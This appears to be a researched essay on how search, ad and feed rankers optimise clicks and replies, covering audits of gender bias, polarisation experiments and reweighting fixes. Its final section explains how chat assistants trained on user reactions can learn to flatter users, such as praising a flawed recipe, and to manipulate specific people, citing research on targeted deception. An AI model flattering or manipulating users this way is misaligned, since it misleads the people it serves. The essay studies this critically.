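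For the largest audit, *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, from "neighbour" to "physicist". They scored gender on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The 685 occupations they could match to official statistics averaged 0.08 in the statistics and 0.15 in the images, or about 54% and 57.5% men. In news text, the same occupations averaged zero. The images were also slightly more male than public opinion, by 0.025 across all the categories they compared.

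In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched for the word "person" in local languages, first in 37 countries and three months later in 52. Men made up about 90% of the people shown in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium. Countries with more gender inequality tended to have more men in their results, but inequality accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. In the 30 countries searched both times, the results differed only slightly between rounds, with a correlation of 0.60.

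Two recent audits show that the problem goes beyond numbers. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google and other sites, although US census data show no systematic age gap at work. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's images showed older men. The gap also appeared among celebrities whose real ages were known, so labellers' judgments of faces don't fully explain it, though the celebrity gap could partly reflect who becomes famous.

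*Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) examined searches for candidates in Switzerland's 2023 election. Women made up about 39% of the people in the images, and the study calls the bias rather small. Even searches specifically for women candidates showed as many men as women.

### Autocomplete and advertisements

Audits of autocomplete examine the searches that an engine suggests as someone types. Kay and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Baker and Potts, in which the suggestions for racial and sexual minorities included more negatively framed questions than those for other groups. *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* (2022) describes an audit by Bonart and colleagues that found slightly more suggestions about emotional and personal topics for female politicians than for male ones.

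Safiya Noble's 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression* catalogues Google queries that returned racist, sexist or stereotyped results. These examples prove that such results occurred and can prompt a company to fix them, but they can't show how common the results were, because Noble did not choose the queries at random.

Checking advertisements for stereotypes means looking at which people see them or which searches trigger them. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that searches for first names associated with Black people brought up more advertisements for public records services than searches for names associated with white people did. Those advertisements were also more likely to suggest looking for an arrest record.

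Advertisers can skew who sees an ad by choosing whom to target, but *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) showed that Facebook's delivery system could also skew it. Even when the study's ads had highly inclusive targeting, their audiences differed by demographic group. The size of the budget, the ad's content, and Facebook's predictions of how relevant the ad would be to different groups all contributed.

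### What companies changed

After the 2015 audit drew attention, Google changed the gender balance of its image results for "CEO" and some other occupations. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah (2022) tested whether the change held when they added a country's name to the search. On both Google and Bing, "CEO" returned a reasonable mix of men and women, but "CEO United States" returned almost all men and "CEO UK" only men. Feng and Shah then tested ten occupations on Google and three foreign engines, and concluded that the engines had not fixed the problem systematically.

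A longer query also changes which images match, so the difference doesn't prove that Google adjusted individual queries by hand. It does show that repeating the famous examples in an audit may make the results look better than they are. Stanford University (2025) reports that Guilbeault's team similarly criticises companies for relying too much on simple filtering.

Meta, Facebook's owner, made a more systematic change because of a lawsuit. The US Justice Department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, and in the settlement Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Meta introduced it for housing advertisements in 2023 and later extended it to employment and credit. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) gives the measure:

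$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\,\big|E_g - D_g\big|$$

Here $E_g$ is group $g$'s share of the people eligible to see the advertisement, and $D_g$ is its share of the times the advertisement was shown. If half of the eligible people are women but 60% of the showings go to men, the variance is half of 0.1 + 0.1, or 10%. The system then adjusts Meta's bids to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women. Of the housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a variance below 10% by gender, and 81% must have a variance below 10% by race.

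The baseline is the eligible audience, so if an advertiser targets a group that is 80% men, an ad shown to 80% men passes. The rule also covers only three kinds of advertisement. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) raises the concern that delivery of ads for other opportunities, such as education, may still be discriminatory.

### Whether clicks are the cause

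In an article from Stanford University (2024), Guilbeault attributes stereotyped image results partly to a feedback loop in which clicks on pictures of female nurses or male bankers lead the engine to show more pictures like them. This is plausible, but the 2024 audit measured the pictures Google returned, not the effect of clicks on them. The audit suggests that the bias comes partly from what people post on blogs and partly from what audiences like, and it leaves the causes to future research.

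The best support for the click explanation comes from another experiment by Kay and colleagues. They made sets of eight pictures with different gender balances and asked people to choose one picture to illustrate the job in a business presentation. People tended to choose pictures that matched the job's majority gender, even after the researchers allowed for how competent, attractive or inappropriate the person looked. They estimated that the odds of choosing a given picture of a man were about twice as high for a job where 90% of workers were men as for one where 10% were. People also gave higher quality ratings to sets that fitted the stereotype. They had no general preference for pictures of men or of women.

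Even a mild preference could have a large effect once a ranker sorts by clicks. Suppose 10,000 pictures of a job are split equally between men and women. Those of men get clicks from 10% of viewers on average and those of women from 9%, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the engine shows the 100 pictures with the highest rates, only about 20 will be of women. (These numbers are made up, and the gaps that most audits find are much smaller.)

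However, choosing a picture for a presentation isn't quite the same as clicking on one. The participants were also paid to judge how well the results matched a query, much like a search company's human raters. If raters share the stereotype, a ranker trained on their judgements would learn it too, so replacing clicks with ratings might not help.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found that an advertisement for careers in science and technology reached more men than women because women were more expensive to reach, not because of click preferences. With made-up prices of $4 per 1,000 showings to men and $5 per 1,000 to women, and 1% of each group clicking, a click costs 40 cents from a man and 50 cents from a woman. A system that buys as many clicks as it can for the money will favour men, even though both groups click at the same rate.

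For image search, the available pictures may be enough to skew the results. In *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, Wang, Liu and Wang tested two image search models, one trained on a huge collection of images and text from across the internet. Both returned severely unbalanced results for gender-neutral queries. Kay and colleagues note that an engine that indexes biased material representatively will return biased results.

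AI image generators also show gender stereotypes, even though they produce new pictures instead of ranking existing ones by clicks. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found men in 93% of pictures of stereotypically male jobs, 22.5% of pictures of stereotypically female jobs and 68% of the rest. But the source material can't fully explain the generators' results either. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which grouped jobs by Finnish employment figures, women appeared in 48% of one model's pictures of gender-balanced jobs and 3% of another's. The developers' choices probably account for much of that difference.

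The wording of a query also affects the results, as the "CEO United States" searches showed. So user preferences probably contribute to stereotyped results but do not explain every case.

A narrow objective, such as a click on one picture or one advertisement, can also lead to a skewed result because it doesn't count who appears in the pictures or who sees the advertisement. Including these in the objective would address the problem directly. Meta's system, for example, adds the make-up of the audience to what the company has to get right.

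### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out how much each cause contributes, a search company could vary one at a time and hold the others fixed:

| Possible cause | What to vary | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Click feedback | Whether the ranker learns from clicks or stays fixed | Results drift apart over several rounds of training |
| Source material | The gender balance of the pictures available | Results differ from the first day, even with a fixed ranker |
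| Query wording | Neutral words added to the same query | Results differ with the same pictures and ranker |
| Price (advertisements only) | Bids that make each group equally cheap to reach | The skew shrinks when prices are equal |

Each group of users would need its own copy of the ranker, because otherwise clicks in one group would change the results in another. The company should also run the test with and without a correction for position bias, the tendency to click on the first results. If the first pictures happen to be of men, this bias could look like a preference for men.

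Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a working image search engine. Kay and colleagues wrote in 2015 that future work might separate the effect of the ranking algorithm from that of the pictures on the web, and the 2024 audit left the question open. The closest work is on advertising, where *Discrimination through optimization* showed that budget and content have separate effects. Feng and Shah isolated the effect of wording fairly well, but outsiders can't turn off a search engine's use of clicks.

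### Ways of changing the results

Engineers can rebalance results without knowing the cause. Feng and Shah propose several methods that reorder a finished list. The simplest gives each picture a fixed chance of swapping places with a random one below it. Another protects the most relevant pictures by giving the picture at rank $i$ in a list of $n$ a weight:

$$W_i = \frac{1 - i/n}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

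The chance of a swap is then $\rho(1 - W_i)$, where engineers choose $\rho$ to set the amount of swapping. In a list of 100 pictures with $\rho$ at 0.5, the first picture has a 0.5% chance of moving down and the tenth a 37% chance. These swaps can break up a block of 20 pictures of men at the top. But if only 11 of the 100 pictures are of women, random swaps will spread those 11 around without adding any more.

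Wang and colleagues intervene earlier, by sampling examples more fairly while the model is being trained. Neither approach changes how the pictures portray people. If most of the available pictures of female construction workers show them in skimpy costumes, moving those pictures up the page could make the stereotype worse. Kay and colleagues therefore suggest selecting for professional-looking pictures as well as for gender balance. To improve the supply, the photo agency Getty Images worked with the Lean In Foundation to create a collection of pictures of working women.

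### Should results mirror the world or correct it?

All these methods need a target. Kay and colleagues compare three without choosing one: leaving or exaggerating the stereotypes, matching employment figures, or showing men and women equally. Matching employment figures would need only small changes and probably have little effect on how people rate the results. Showing men and women equally might lower those ratings at first, though people's expectations could change as they got used to the new results.

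The case for mirroring is that people use search to find out what the world is like. A results page on which half the members of parliament are women would misrepresent most parliaments. But employment figures partly reflect past discrimination, and results that repeat them may help it continue. Rohrbach and colleagues raise this worry about politics, where voters may hesitate to support women they think others won't elect.

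How much stereotypes in search results matter depends on how strongly the results affect people's beliefs, and experiments suggest the effect is small for familiar jobs. Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in an occupation, then two weeks later showed them altered results and asked again. The results accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. If two people start with the same estimate and one sees results with 20% women while the other sees 80%, their second estimates would differ by only about 4 percentage points.

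The effect is larger when people know little about a job. Vlasceanu and Amodio used four obscure jobs, including peruker (a wigmaker). After seeing results with equal numbers of men and women, people picked a woman as the person more likely to do the job 58% of the time, compared with 31% after results with 90% men. They were also more willing to choose a woman for the job. The choice was hypothetical and came right after they saw the pictures, so the effect on real hiring could be much weaker.

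Rohrbach and colleagues tested the political case on 607 people in the United States and Britain. Those who saw results with one woman for every nine men underestimated women's share of the lower chamber by 10.9 percentage points on average. Those who saw equal numbers of women and men were almost exactly right on average, so they did not conclude from the results that half the members were women. In a second experiment, balanced results led to slight overestimates. The nine-to-one results were much more lopsided than those Google returned for most parliaments. Neither experiment measured the effect of years of searching.

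These findings weaken the main objection to balanced results, since a single page misled people very little. They also weaken the case for balancing results that already match the world, because the harm appeared with far more extreme results. Some of the worst results are neither balanced nor accurate. About half of all people are women, so a search for "person" that returns 90% men fails both standards. So did the 2013 results for "CEO", which showed 11% women when the real figure was 27%.

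## Correcting the goal with what users say they want

Clicks, likes and replies record what people do. A company can also ask people what they want to see and use their answers, known as stated preferences, to correct the objective. Most of the evidence on this comes from social media feeds, because researchers can study a feed without the platform's help. They recruit volunteers to install a browser extension, which can record the posts a platform sends or rearrange them before they appear.

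### Whether people want the posts they get

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) used an extension in February 2023 to compare two lists of posts for each of 806 American users of Twitter (now X). One list was the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown. The other was the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order. For each post, they said what the author seemed to be feeling, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

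The posts Twitter's ranking chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger scores followed a bell curve, the average post it chose would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological posts. Among political posts alone, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents was higher by 0.24, and people felt worse about those opponents after reading.

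Overall, people rated the posts Twitter's ranking chose slightly higher than the most recent posts, by 0.06. But they rated the political posts it chose lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking got people to spend more time on the platform, so the company couldn't tell from time spent that people wanted these political posts less.

Milli and colleagues then made a third list by picking, from the same 20 or so posts, the ten that each person most wanted to see. They scored each post by whether the person wanted to see posts like it (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and broke ties at random. This list had less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than Twitter's, and more happiness. Whether someone wants to see posts like this one is about as narrow a question as whether they will reply to it, but the answer covers more of what they care about. The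 comparison therefore suggests that covering more of what users care about can reduce side effects even when the objective is no broader.

The third list also had a drawback. It was less partisan almost entirely because it left out posts from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's list did, but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two lists.

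When the researchers made a small change, breaking ties by whether a post was hostile to the other side, hostile content fell a good deal without a rise in posts from the reader's own side. A platform might do better, because it has far more than 20 posts to choose from. About half of the posts in this pool had already been selected based on engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil posts from opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the comparison covers only one point in time.

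### Replies as a misleading signal

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feeds of 715 American X users with their answers to a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism. Posts from accounts the users followed mostly fitted their values, but the posts that X's ranking was more likely to promote tended to conflict with those values. One reason for this mismatch may be that people often reply to posts they object to.

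People liked and reposted plenty of content that fitted their values, but they often replied to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the researchers found signs that X's ranking learned much more from replies than from likes. Someone who argued with an infuriating post would then see more like it.

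The researchers write in *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* (Fast Company Middle East) that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Their evidence suggests that Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. Epstein told 404 Media that X could also have more right-wing content, and that finding out would take more research.

The study observed feeds without changing them, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed the explanation. He said that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke people into responding, and that giving more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts had cut it roughly tenfold. That figure is a company insider's claim.

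People may want to see a post that conflicts with their values. Someone who cares about nature, for example, may want to know about a plan to drain a local wetland so they can argue against it. Milli and colleagues handle this better because they ask about the post itself. Together, the two studies make it likely that X was treating at least some objections to posts as requests for more like them. A reply is a single response to a single post, so a narrow signal was enough to cause this problem.

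### Whether feeds change political attitudes

Ratings given straight after reading a post don't show whether a feed has lasting effects. In one of the largest early tests for such effects, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. This substantially changed the political content of the feeds, and people used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments on Meta's platforms that limited reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources didn't reduce polarisation either.

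*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a more targeted change on 1,256 X users. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. Participants' feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them to the feed for another. Each group had its own control group.

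Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing fewer of the posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Both ranges of uncertainty come close to including zero (the first is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), but chance is a less likely explanation because the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as expected. People also reported about 5 points less anger, out of 100, while using the feed with fewer of these posts. No such difference in emotions appeared in the survey after the experiment.

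In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared X's whole ranked feed with its chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and analysed them separately by the feed they had used before. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more. Their opinions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching the other way had no significant effect on opinions.

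| Experiment | Change to the feed | Feelings towards the other party | Opinions on policy and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking switched off | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Fewer hostile political posts | 2.11 degrees warmer | Not reported |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | More hostile political posts | 2.48 degrees colder | Not reported |
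| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Ranking switched on | No significant effect | More conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Ranking switched off | No significant effect | No significant effect |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different changes. Replacing a whole feed did not change feelings about the other party on X or on Meta's platforms. Removing specific posts did. A chronological feed can still contain a lot of hostility if the people you follow post it, whereas Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to the posts they targeted by 91%.

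Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking changed opinions when they switched it on but not when they switched it off, which they attribute partly to whom people follow. Among people new to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who had already been using the ranked feed kept following such accounts after it was switched off, so their chronological feeds still contained those accounts' posts. An experiment that only switches a ranking off, as Meta's did, would miss any effect that persists through the accounts people already follow.

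About three times as many people took part in the switch-off test as in the switch-on test, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the difference. But only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which isn't X's default, and these people may react differently from everyone else. The platforms also differed, and only the Meta experiments took place during a national election. Nobody has shown that switching Meta's rankings on for new users would have changed their opinions.

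### Changing the weights

If replies mislead a ranker, the simplest correction is to count them less. X's ranker predicts how likely a particular person is to take each of about sixty actions on a post, such as liking or reporting it. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, P(a)$$

X published its working weights on August 13, 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). The example below uses made-up probabilities and the weights listed in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code. Post A explains a new tax rule, and post B insults the supporters of a political party. The reader follows both authors.

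| Action | Weight | Chance for post A | Chance for post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0.02% |
| **Score** | | **0.200** | **0.313** |

Post B ranks first, and replies contribute 0.30 of its 0.313 score. If X cut the reply weight from 5 to 1, post A would score 0.160 and post B 0.073. The order would reverse even though the posts, the reader and the accuracy of the predictions stayed the same. The two posts tie at a reply weight of about 2.7.

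X chose a more selective correction, raising the reply weight for original posts from 5 to 20 when the reader and the author follow each other. If the reader and the author of post A do, A's score becomes 0.350 and it moves ahead of B. This seems to be the boost that Bier described as "15x", although the code adds 15 to the weight, which makes it four times as large.

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one reader will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. The report weight is 468 times as large as the like weight, which people on X misread as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score noticeably. In the example, a 0.02% chance of a report lowers the score by 0.047, about as much as a 9% chance of a like raises it.

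Twitter also adjusted the weights in its formula so often that it put them in a separate file when it first published the formula in 2023, according to Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Narayanan welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by marking posts they don't want.

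According to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, while the weight for likes rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so the penalty became weaker even though the published number grew. The penalty was about 86 times the weight of a like in August and about 79 times in December.

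Mick also reports that X now labels posts that press people to reply, share or click, and that X says it doesn't count predicted replies to those posts. The public code doesn't show whether this rule is active. The rule would deal with one weakness of any fixed weights, which is that publishers can tailor posts to the action with the largest weight, as they told Facebook they had done after its 2018 change.

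### Surveys, limits and ratings

Changing the weights can only rebalance the reactions that a platform already records. To include something new, such as whether people were glad to have seen a post, the platform has to ask them. It can put a short question under a small share of posts and train a model on the answers, which serve as the label $y$ in the earlier training formula. The model can then predict how each person would answer for every post, and the prediction becomes one more term in the weighted sum. X's feed has a place for a survey in its twelfth slot, but JOPR's account doesn't cover what X does with the answers.

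Surveys can also help a platform interpret behaviour. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that counts passive engagement, such as lingering on a post, only as far as it predicts what people say they want. If people often lingered on photographs of car crashes but said they didn't want to see them, lingering on one would add little or nothing to its score.

A weighted sum always allows trade-offs, so enough predicted replies can outweigh any amount of predicted harm. A limit works differently. It tells the system to raise engagement only while some measure of harm stays below a threshold:

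$$\text{maximise engagement} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{harm} \le h$$

Piccardi and colleagues' rule resembles a limit, because it moved a post with four of the eight hostile features down the feed no matter how many likes the post was expected to get. If post B had four of them, changing the reply weight could not move it back up. The drawback of such a sharp cutoff is that a post with three of the features keeps its place, and a publisher who knows the rule could learn to stop at three.

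Limits depend on someone to judge which posts are harmful. Search engines pay human raters to make similar judgments, but a feed contains far more new material, and much of it matters only to the author's friends. Researchers have therefore used language models to imitate raters. Piccardi and colleagues report that their model agreed with trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. A model can check millions of posts, but it will also repeat the annotators' shared mistakes at that scale. Another option is to rate news outlets instead of posts, since there are far fewer of them.

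### Letting users set the values

A platform can let each user choose the weights instead of setting them itself. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model rates how strongly each post expresses each of a set of basic human values, and users choose a weight for each value. If someone gives caring for others a weight of 2 and tradition a weight of 1, a post rated 3 for caring and 1 for tradition scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.

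The order produced by participants' settings did not correlate with the order of their existing engagement-ranked feeds. The researchers conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values people want to see. That may be right, but the two orders would differ a good deal anyway, because a score based only on values ignores topic, writing quality and whether the author is a friend. Epstein and colleagues' article for Fast Company Middle East offers more direct support, reporting that people were quite good at telling a feed that fitted their stated values from one that didn't.

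Value controls could also narrow what people see. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which everything matches the reader's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". Michael Bernstein, another of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that feeds should balance confrontation and agreement. To widen their feeds with the controls, users could at most give weight to a value such as tolerance and hope that the language model labels posts accordingly.

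### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

The longest test of alternative feeds is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition in which researchers proposed new rankings and a panel of judges helped choose among them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three entries and two rankings of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 participants in total. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension changed the feeds of five groups and left a control group's feeds unchanged.

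- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took positions that people don't expect of them.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
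- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of a bell curve past about 1% of other people. The gap between how warmly participants felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100, because they felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but that figure was for warmth towards the other party alone.

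Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The organisers don't know why. The rise suggests that X's ranking wasn't already the best possible one for keeping people on the site, so X, though perhaps not Facebook, seems to have had room to reduce polarisation without reducing the time users spent there.

People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of this decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read, and notes that the organisers had no chance to test and refine the rankings with users first. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the best compromise. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations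 without a statistically significant fall in reported experience, though the trial was too small to show that it was better than the others.

The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. They found none on support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. The last result is surprising because one ranking added news. With ten outcomes, chance alone could produce one or two significant results, so the small effect on polarisation needs to be replicated. But it fits with the earlier experiment on X, and all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction.

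Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted these rankings itself. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while people mostly use social media on their phones. Politicians and journalists also had no reason to change what they posted when only a few thousand volunteers saw the new rankings, but they might if everyone did. The prediction is reasonable given how publishers have responded to other rankings, but the experiment couldn't test it.

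### Researchers who built the feeds themselves

An extension can only rearrange the posts a platform sends and add a few that researchers supply. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders write whole rankings. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports a Bluesky trial with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans around the 2024 US election. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three feeds for eight weeks: a ranking by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a "diversified extremity" ranking. The last moved down posts from unusually prolific users, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive conversation.

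Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. People with that feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But they did not post, like or share differently, so a platform that tracked only behaviour would have missed these changes in perception.

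The diversified ranking reduced toxic and outraged content, and after the election people enjoyed Bluesky more with it than with the engagement ranking. This is more encouraging than the small fall in reported experience in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. But the researchers also built the engagement ranking themselves. Platforms have spent years refining their rankings, which would probably be harder to beat on enjoyment. Bluesky's users also lean left.

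Reducing outrage in a feed can also give people a false impression of what is normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reported four studies of a simulated social network with 7,295 participants. Engagement rankings led people to overestimate how common moral and emotional political posts were. A ranking that favoured posts with appeal across the political divide showed fewer of them, but people then underestimated how common some of them were. Anyone who corrects a feed has to decide whether it should reflect how people really talk, much as an image search engine has to choose a baseline.

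### Sparse and flattering answers

Stated preferences are scarce compared with clicks. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment viewed an average of 158 posts a day. If a platform asked each person about a single post each week, it would get one answer for every 1,100 or so posts if everybody responded, but most people ignore surveys. Asking more often would annoy users. The predictor therefore has to generalise from very little data, and it will be least reliable for unusual posts and for people who seldom use the platform.

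The people who do answer may also differ from the rest. Suppose 4% of heavy users and 1% of light users answer. Without a correction, each heavy user counts four times as much as each light user in the training data. Engineers could weight each answer by one divided by the chance of getting it, as they do with clicks on results that few people see. This works only if they can estimate that chance and if, among similar users, those who answer want roughly the same things as those who don't.

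Some people will answer as the person they would like to be. Many would presumably say, if asked in general terms, that they want more news from credible sources, yet Add News was one of the two rankings that most worsened people's reported experience. Questions about a particular post, like those Milli and colleagues asked, are less likely to produce such answers than questions about values, but they still can. Behaviour doesn't always show what people want either. When answers and behaviour disagree, a company learns only that at least one of them is a poor proxy for what people want from that kind of post.

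Even honest answers would leave out people other than the reader. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* argues that surveys and engagement signals both focus on individual values, and that a feed must model other values directly to reflect them. For example, the list of posts that people most wanted to see was made without input from their opponents. Readers were happier with it, but it contained about as much hostility towards those opponents as before.

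### Who sets the weights

Each of these corrections gives somebody control over the goal. When a platform sets the weights, its business interests affect them. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the calmer feed had no statistically significant effect on engagement, though its users liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and shared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. The researchers think any effect would be small, but a study of this size could easily miss a loss of a few per cent, which most companies would care about.

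Researchers who choose the weights have to make political judgements. For example, somebody decided that opposition to cooperation between the parties counts as a hostile feature, though a voter may have good reasons to oppose a particular compromise. Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that their intervention affected supporters of one party more than the other. That addresses the worry about uneven effects, but it doesn't settle who should decide which features count as hostile.

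Giving users the controls avoids some of this, but many people may never use them. In 2023, X let people choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, though some of them no doubt preferred it. If value controls also had default settings, the company that chose the defaults would still be setting the goal for most of its users.

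## When a chat assistant learns from user reactions

Search engines and feeds choose among items that other people made. Suppose someone wants an opinion on their own carrot cake recipe, which has four times too much baking soda. A search engine can only show existing pages, none of which praises that recipe, but a chat assistant can write that the recipe looks wonderful. A search ranker can reward a misleading title only after a publisher has written it, whereas an assistant trained on reactions can produce the flattering text itself.

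Learning from user reactions complicates the distinction between narrow and broad objectives. A heart on one reply seems narrow as an objective because it is as immediate and well defined as a click on one search result. But a chat assistant writes its own output, so it has many more ways to win a heart than a search engine has to win a click. It can be right, be charming, agree with a mistaken belief or say goodbye at a good moment.

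### From a reaction to a training signal

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, and then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. Training on users' reactions comes after that and has three steps:

1. The company logs each conversation, the assistant's reply and whether the user reacted, for instance with a thumbs-up.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the reaction from the conversation and the reply.
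3. The assistant writes several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In the second step, let $s$ be 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the predicted chance of a reaction. Training reduces the penalty

$$-\big[s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

When a reaction happens, the penalty is 4.6 if the model gave it a 1% chance and 0.69 if the model gave it a 50% chance.

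The more established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually relies on paid raters, who see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score $r$, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted choice:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. Both replies answer the same message, so the topic can't explain the choice. User reactions, however, come from separate conversations, so the reward model has to separate the effect of the reply from that of the topic or something said earlier.

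A reward model may lose little accuracy when it learns from single replies instead of pairs. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took a public set of paired comparisons and kept only one reply from each pair. A reward model trained on these single replies was 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the pairs. But the labels still came from the original comparisons, and real user reactions are noisier.

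A chat assistant also has less information about raters than about users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the rater who will judge its reply. It can therefore learn to exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average. But a user's messages reveal a good deal about the person who will react, so training can produce different behaviour for different people.

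### Training Meta AI to win hearts

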